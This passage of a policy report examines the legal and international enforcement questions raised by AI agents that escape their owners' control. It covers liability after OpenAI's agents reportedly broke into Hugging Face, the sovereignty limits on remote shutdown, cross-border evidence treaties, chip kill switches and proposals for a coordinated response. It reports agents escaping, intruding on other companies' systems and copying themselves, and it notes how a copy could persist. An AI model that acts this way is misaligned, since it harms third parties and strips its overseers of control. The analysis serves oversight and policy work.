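The AI company gets what it asked for, but it may not have solved its problem. The provider's records show that two days before the suspension, the server sent 2.8 terabytes to an address at another company. The transfer was probably a second copy of the system, so the AI company has to start again with that company. If the records go back only 30 days and the customer rented the server 60 days ago, nobody can tell whether the customer made other copies in the first month.

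Even a very good search may miss a copy. If there are ten copies and investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all ten is 35% (0.9¹⁰). The thief needs just one remaining copy to make more. The owner can still seek damages if it can identify the thief and the thief has money.

### Who pays for the damage

An owner whose agent escapes may have to defend a lawsuit as well as recover the agent. Hugging Face at first tried to negotiate after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' full activity records, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

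Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which that argument had succeeded. Air Canada made a similar argument, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate a passenger for the chatbot's bad advice.

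Business groups feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about who or what caused the harm. The final text, in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. OpenAI could still argue, for example, that people who left Hugging Face credentials exposed online were partly responsible. A developer whose weights were stolen could still blame the thief, but couldn't argue that the model acted alone. A cloud provider that only rented out the server might not count as a developer, modifier or user.

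AB 316 therefore removes an excuse but doesn't make the developer automatically liable. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care. A victim would usually have to prove that the company was negligent in testing, releasing or monitoring the model. OpenAI's decision in June to let its evaluation continue after an alert would be useful evidence. But US courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which could be a problem for a victim that mainly lost staff time.

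The CFAA also lets victims sue, generally for losses of at least $5,000. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company may be liable for recklessness if it disables a model's safeguards, gives it a hacking task and leaves it a route to the internet. But the provision they cite requires intentional access as well as reckless damage, and OpenAI didn't tell its agents to enter Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues also cite the 1991 appeal ruling against Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread further than he intended, but Morris had released it onto other people's computers himself. The CFAA also bars civil claims for negligently designed software.

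Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) finds intent hardest to prove when an agent does something its operator could not reasonably have anticipated. Intent is easier to prove if the operator ignored earlier warnings or deliberately avoided learning what the agent was doing. OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet in May, so it would have trouble presenting the July escape as a complete surprise.

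Website owners can strengthen their legal position by expressly telling an agent's operator to keep out. Amazon did this with Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent entered customers' accounts with their permission. A judge found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and temporarily barred the access, but Alston & Bird note that the order was on hold during an appeal.

Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack are testing these rules. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September 2026 under California's unfair-competition law. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST wants a court order against unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

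The weakest point in LASST's case is that the agents didn't attack LASST. It has to show an injury of its own, and relies on the "dozens of hours" its staff spent briefing people about the incident, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes. That may be enough to bring the case, because California's supreme court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in 2023. It is less clear that the staff time counts as "harm to the plaintiff" caused by AI, as AB 316 requires.

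California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't face that problem because he sues on behalf of the public. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

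California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI reportedly told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person who saw a misleading safety statement as a separate violation.

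Other remedies may matter more. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho suggests that a judge could order better monitoring, and that the evidence the two sides exchange could give a fuller account of the attack (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The public might never see that evidence if the parties settle.

A new EU directive will make manufacturers liable for defective software sold from 9 December 2026, even if the claimant can't prove negligence. But only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't, and the directive doesn't cover a research model that nobody has put on the market.

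Courts have yet to decide the central questions about escaped agents. Cohen and colleagues found no ruling on how to measure intent under the CFAA when an AI system, rather than a person, carries out an intrusion. Courts also have little guidance on how to divide the cost when one company publishes a model, another builds an agent from it and a third runs the agent. Britain's criminal law may also have a gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya questions whether the Computer Misuse Act 1990 clearly covers someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that goes on to hack others.

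## Enforcement when the system or its owner is abroad

A court's order has no force in another country unless the authorities there agree to carry it out. An owner who traces a stolen robot or model abroad therefore needs either help from foreign courts, police or companies, or a remote off switch built in before the system left. Foreign help is often slow, and many foreign buyers don't want systems with such a switch.

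### Making law and enforcing it

International law separates the power to make law from the power to enforce it. Japan may make it a crime to attack a Japanese hospital from a computer in the Netherlands, but it can't send officers to seize the computer without Dutch consent. This limit on enforcement is usually traced to the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it.

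*Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) explains that a state also needs some link to conduct abroad before its law can apply. For example, the conduct may have begun or taken effect on the state's territory, the offender may be its national, or its security may be at stake. Several states will often have such a link to the same agent, and no customary rule decides whose claim comes first. Both European and Chinese lawyers worked on the report, so its account of the basic rule probably isn't controversial.

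Private lawsuits have a similar limit. An owner who wins an order for the return of a robot has to ask a court in the country where the robot is now to recognise the order. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention makes this easier among its members, but it doesn't cover judgments on intellectual property or the interim orders that an owner needs most urgently.

### Whether remote disabling breaks the rule

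Foreign police who unplug a server in Warsaw are clearly exercising power in Poland. Lawyers disagree about whether an officer in Washington who remotely deletes a program on that server is also doing so.

On the strictest view, the officer needs Polish consent just as much as the police on the plane do. Many governments support this view. *The Prohibition on Extraterritorial Enforcement Jurisdiction in the Datasphere* (Lubin, 2022) describes a 2013 United Nations survey in which about two-thirds of 47 responding states said that foreign police may not enter computer systems without going through formal channels. The other third would allow it in some cases, such as when the crime is serious and urgent or nobody can tell which country the data is in.

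Other lawyers judge an operation by its effects. The *Tallinn Manual* is a non-binding study by international lawyers that governments often consult. According to *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, most of the lawyers who wrote it don't think that merely installing malicious code on a foreign computer violates international law. The paper disagrees with them. CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, part of a legal guide from a NATO-accredited research centre, finds that a severely destructive operation clearly violates sovereignty, but that states haven't agreed on a threshold for milder ones.

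*Sovereignty in Cyberspace* examines a dispute over whether sovereignty is a binding rule or only a principle behind other rules. Britain takes the second view, which leaves more room for remote operations. Lubin also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt to treat officials who search a foreign computer from their own country as acting at home. That would nearly abolish the rule against enforcement abroad for computers, and a government that accepted it would have to accept foreign police searching computers on its territory in the same way.

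States are less strict about cross-border operations in practice than most of them are in their public statements. The Netherlands stated in 2019 that investigating across a border without permission is traditionally considered a violation of sovereignty. Yet Lubin reports that Dutch police had earlier acted against a foreign botnet and a hidden server without seeking help from the countries involved. Rosenberg (2023), in *Seizing the Means of Disruption*, argues that existing international law deals so poorly with such operations that states have begun to disregard it. States may tolerate botnet takedowns because everybody benefits from them. A government would probably react differently if foreign police switched off a data centre used by its own companies.

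These arguments make a reversible lock easier to defend than a command that burns out a chip, because the command does damage that somebody has to repair. Refusing to renew an operating licence is easier still to defend, because the licensor does nothing to the foreign machine, which stops when it receives no renewal message. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline worked similarly, since the US government directed it at an American company and the effects reached users abroad.

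The sovereignty rule binds states, not private owners. A company that locks its stolen robot in another country doesn't violate the rule, though it may break that country's computer-crime law. If a government orders the company to lock the robot, doing so may count as the government's own act.

### When nobody knows which country it is

Investigators can't ask a foreign government for consent to search a computer if they don't know which country it is in. Since 2016, US judges have been able to authorise a remote search of a computer whose location someone has concealed by technical means, according to *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020). Critics warned that the FBI would search computers in other countries without realising it.

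Lubin quotes the lawyer Stephen Allen as arguing that, under current law, police who don't know where data is should do nothing. Lubin finds this unacceptable for serious crimes and suggests a compromise that would let police use remote methods to identify the computer or its user, but then require them to seek the other country's cooperation. The compromise seems right for most escaped agents, because it also reduces the risk of deleting files on an innocent company's server. It would work less well for a model that copies itself every few hours, which might have moved before anyone answered the request.

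### Requests between governments

Police traditionally obtain evidence from another country through mutual legal assistance. They prepare a request, which a central office checks and sends to its counterpart abroad. The authorities there decide whether their own law allows them to carry it out, and they may also need a local court order. The evidence then returns by the same route.

*Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, by Nyman Gibson Miralis, reports that replies to requests for mutual legal assistance took between 6 and 24 months in an assessment the Council of Europe began in 2013. Those figures are old, but Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* still describes varying response times and procedures not designed for electronic evidence. If a host keeps its connection records for 30 days, they will be gone long before a request that takes six months is answered.

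The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, in force since 2004, deals with that problem by letting one country ask another to have data preserved while the first prepares its full request. Each member has a contact point open at all hours. Current members include the United States but not Russia or China (Council of Europe, *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026).

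The Convention also lets police obtain data stored in another member country without asking that country's government, if the data is public or someone with lawful authority over it agrees to disclose it. An owner could therefore let police read the records in its cloud account abroad. Russia objects to this clause because it lets a computer's owner consent in place of the state. The clause covers access to data and gives police no right to delete a program.

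Police need the slower route of a formal request to have a system removed from a computer abroad. Members must have the power to copy data on computers in their territory and make it inaccessible, and other members can ask them to use that power. Dutch police could thus remove a stolen model from a Dutch server for Japan, but only after Japan's formal request has gone through.

A second protocol to the Convention would let investigators ask a foreign host directly for a customer's name and address, and would speed up help in emergencies. The protocol is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, and the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories but only four ratifications as of November 2026. Hungary and Costa Rica still require foreign investigators to notify local prosecutors of every order they send directly to a host, according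 to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime is further from taking effect. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, states that 40 countries must join before it enters into force. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) counted 95 signatories and three ratifications in early November. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. China and Russia have signed, so the treaty could eventually reach countries that the Budapest Convention doesn't. The United States was not on the database's list.

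Like the Budapest Convention, the UN treaty provides for urgent preservation of data and round-the-clock contact points. But its members haven't settled how outside groups may take part in reviewing it, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). China and Russia already want to add offences involving AI. Adding offences would do little for a victim while the basic treaty still needs 37 more members.

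All these treaties also assume that a crime has been committed, but there may be no crime if nobody intended the agent to break in. Police can start investigating if they suspect that a person is responsible, but a foreign authority could refuse further help once it learns that nobody was.

### Going directly to the host

The European Union now has a much faster system among its own members. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to order a host in another to produce data within 10 days, or within 8 hours in an emergency. They can also order a host to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30 (McCann FitzGerald, *E-Evidence Regulation*). Denmark is outside the system, and Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in preparations by the Netherlands and many other states.

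It is too early to know how often hosts meet these legal deadlines. Eight hours would be fast enough to help with a spreading model. If copies doubled every six hours, their number would grow about two and a half times in that period. In ten days they would have time to double 40 times, so the ordinary ten-day deadline would help only in working out afterwards what happened.

Investigators can also ask a foreign company to help voluntarily. Eurojust's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* (2025) reports that the average success rate of EU requests to a group of service providers rose from 58% in 2018 to 76% in 2024. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let each country's authorities send orders directly to the other's companies, but it has no such agreement with the EU. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Digital Evidence in Europe* calls for the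 United States and the EU to resume talks.

| Route | Status in early December 2026 | Speed | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal request between governments | In use | 6 to 24 months when assessed in 2013–14 | Evidence, or a search and removal by local police |
| Budapest Convention | In force, 82 members | Contact at any hour, but evidence still needs a formal request | Preservation of data, then as above |
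| Second protocol to it | Not in force, 4 of 5 ratifications | Untested | Customer details directly from a host |
| UN Convention | Not in force, 3 of 40 ratifications | Untested | Preservation and exchange of evidence |
| EU orders to hosts | In force, except in Denmark | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Data, or its preservation |
| Voluntary help from a host | Depends on the host | No fixed time | Data, or suspension of the account |

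Only voluntary help is likely to stop an agent within hours, because the fast legal routes deal with data and leave the program running. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records without waiting for any government. US botnet cases combine court orders with voluntary help. Lubin describes the FBI and Microsoft obtaining orders that bound American companies, then showing them to foreign internet providers and asking those providers to cooperate.

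### An agent spread over four countries

Suppose a Canadian freight company loses control of an agent. The agent rents a server in the Netherlands, pays for it with a stolen login to a payment account in Viet Nam, and breaks into a Japanese hospital's booking system. Japan can apply its law because the damage is there, the Netherlands because the program runs there, and Canada because the owner is Canadian. Viet Nam can investigate the misuse of the account.

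The hospital's security staff trace the attack to an address at the Dutch host and send the host their records. If the host finds the records convincing, it can copy the server's memory and disk and suspend the account the same day. It doesn't need a treaty to do this because it owns the server and its contract lets it suspend customers.

Meanwhile, Japanese police call the Dutch contact point under the Budapest Convention and ask for the connection records to be preserved. They can't use the EU's fast orders, which are open only to its member states. Japanese officers might be able to log in to the server and delete the program themselves, but on the strict view this would violate Dutch sovereignty.

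The saved disk contains a token for the Canadian company's email system. The Dutch host tells the company, which revokes the token from its own office. If the agent calls a commercial model over the internet, the model's provider can also cut it off without acting in another country.

Japan's request to Viet Nam will probably be the slowest part. Viet Nam doesn't belong to the Budapest Convention, and the UN Convention, which it has ratified, isn't in force, so the request has to rely on whatever arrangements the two countries have made between themselves. An answer may take months. The delay hardly matters for stopping this server, but the same payment account may be paying for three more that nobody has found.

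The case becomes much harder if the server is in a country that won't help. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes police cooperation as cumbersome even between allies and typically impossible with adversaries. Japan and Canada could still block the server's traffic, revoke the agent's credentials and try to freeze its money. An agent with its own copy of the weights and enough bitcoin could keep running despite these measures, although it would have fewer ways to do damage.

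### China's questions to Nvidia

An off switch controlled by the chip's maker avoids these delays because the maker can use it from its own country, but foreign buyers distrust it for the same reason. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

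Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors for remote access or control. The regulator offered no technical evidence for its accusation about the H20, and it may also have wanted to steer buyers toward Chinese chips. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that after the US approved limited exports of a better chip, the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, in order to create demand for Chinese chips.

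The suspicion was still partly reasonable, because buyers have no good way to check. Nvidia could show inspectors its firmware, but a later update could change it, and a flaw hidden in the silicon might escape any inspection. Chinese buyers would also have to believe that the US government would never order Nvidia to add a switch.

Reassuring them has become harder since Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. The tool can't switch off a chip, but a Chinese official could present it as the first half of what the regulator warned about.

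### Chinese buses in Norway

Western buyers have the same worry about Chinese machines. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older model from the Dutch maker VDL. It did the tests underground, where outside signals couldn't interfere.

Ruter found that Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including to the system that controls the battery and power supply. In theory, the maker could use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter did not find that anyone could steer the bus remotely, and the bus's cameras were not connected to the internet. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates remotely.

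Ruter's evidence is firmer than what the Chinese regulator gave about Nvidia, because Ruter examined a real vehicle and identified the connection. But it shows only what Yutong could do, and any maker that can update a vehicle's control software remotely has much the same power. Yutong said it follows the law wherever its vehicles operate and uses the data for maintenance and improvement.

An operator can disconnect the bus and still drive it, because its outside connections run through a single point. Ruter also planned stricter requirements for future purchases and a way to delay incoming updates so it could examine them before they reached the bus. Cutting the connection completely would be simpler, but the bus would miss security fixes, and its owner could no longer lock it remotely if someone stole it.

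### Europe after the June shutdown

In June 2026 many foreign users of Anthropic's models learned that the US government could cut off their access overnight. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting a model that was then "switched off by a foreign government". Bracy quotes both in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

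The order reinforced an existing European policy. Earlier that month, the European Commission had proposed a package to strengthen Europe's own chips, AI and cloud services. Elly Rostoum, writing for the transatlantic think tank CEPA, concludes that allied governments now know Washington can restrict access to American AI on its own. The US lifted the controls within three weeks, but it can still impose such controls again.

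The day after the order, the rival Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as access without borders. Another rival, the leading Japanese laboratory Sakana, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising but not for the models, because training a large model takes much longer than a day.

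They also cite a rise in the use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. Their share rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have had causes other than the June order, and low prices are an obvious candidate. But the rise does show that customers who want to leave have alternatives.

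Each time a government uses a shutdown switch for a reason that foreign buyers find unconvincing, it gives them a reason to choose systems without one. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to stop dangerous models, because customers who leave a hosted American model for downloaded weights move from a system that its maker can shut down in seconds to one that nobody can recall. One such downloadable model, GLM-5.2, completed a self-copying sequence in Anthropic's tests.

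### Sharing the switch

The dispute is partly about who counts as the owner. A freight company that owns a robot wants to lock it from anywhere in the world. If the company sells the robot to a Norwegian port, the port becomes the owner and wants nobody in the seller's country to have that power. Governments tend to want remote locks in the systems their companies export but not in the systems they import.

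One possible compromise is to share control with the buyer's government, which could be done by adapting Petrie's proposal to divide the power to sign chip licences among several parties. The effect would depend on whether a chip needs one signature or two to keep working.

| Who must sign the licence | Can the maker alone cut off an honest buyer? | What it takes to stop a smuggled chip |
|---|---|---|
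| The maker | Yes | The maker refuses |
| Either the maker or the buyer's government | No | Both refuse |
| Both the maker and the buyer's government | Yes | Either refuses |

The middle arrangement offers buyers the most protection. It could still work against smuggling through a third country if that country's government wanted to help, because the government could refuse to sign for chips that had left its territory. But a government that quietly approved of the smuggling could keep every chip running. The US would probably insist on being able to refuse on its own, which is what buyers fear. Shared signing is therefore most promising between allies, who don't expect each other to cheat, though nobody has yet built it for AI chips.

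For machines such as buses, a sales contract could let the buyer hold back updates, require notice before any remote lock, and limit locks to theft or immediate danger. A contract wouldn't stop a maker whose government ordered it to break the terms, so a city that depends on its buses also needs a way to disconnect them from the maker.

### Proposals for a joint response

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that responding to an AI system that has spread through many countries would require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. His most severe response to an accidental loss of control includes simultaneous shutdowns in several jurisdictions. But his framework leaves out the international politics that would decide whether those shutdowns happened.

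The Carnegie Endowment more modestly proposes standardising how countries consent to takedowns and take part in them. Countries could agree in advance to let a partner's police remove certain kinds of malicious program from computers on their territory, perhaps on condition that the partner reports what it did. Prior consent would settle the question of sovereignty between those countries and save the time a separate request takes, but it would not cover the countries least likely to cooperate.

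Recent political declarations contain weaker commitments. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

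The shared alerts are the most useful part of the Call. In July, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack to connect it to its own agents, and a working alert system might have shortened that delay. But the Call doesn't oblige anyone to shut down a system, preserve evidence or help another country's police, and a signatory that kept an incident to itself would risk only embarrassment.

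Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He can't compel them to. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the US, China and Russia can each veto them.

A year is little time to negotiate a comprehensive treaty. The UN cybercrime convention took almost five years to negotiate and, almost two years after its adoption, has three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. Governments have agreed on narrow duties much faster. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, they took only five months to adopt a convention that requires states to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

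A similar agreement for AI could require each country to keep a contact point for escaped systems, warn others promptly, and have hosts preserve evidence. It could also require a host to suspend a clearly identified agent for a few days while a local judge reviewed the case. The first three duties would cost governments little and closely resemble what the Budapest Convention already requires for crime. Suspension would be harder to agree on, because a government might use it to silence a competitor's service or a critic's website. The local judge would need the power to refuse a suspension, and the country that requested it should pay for the losses if the request was mistaken.
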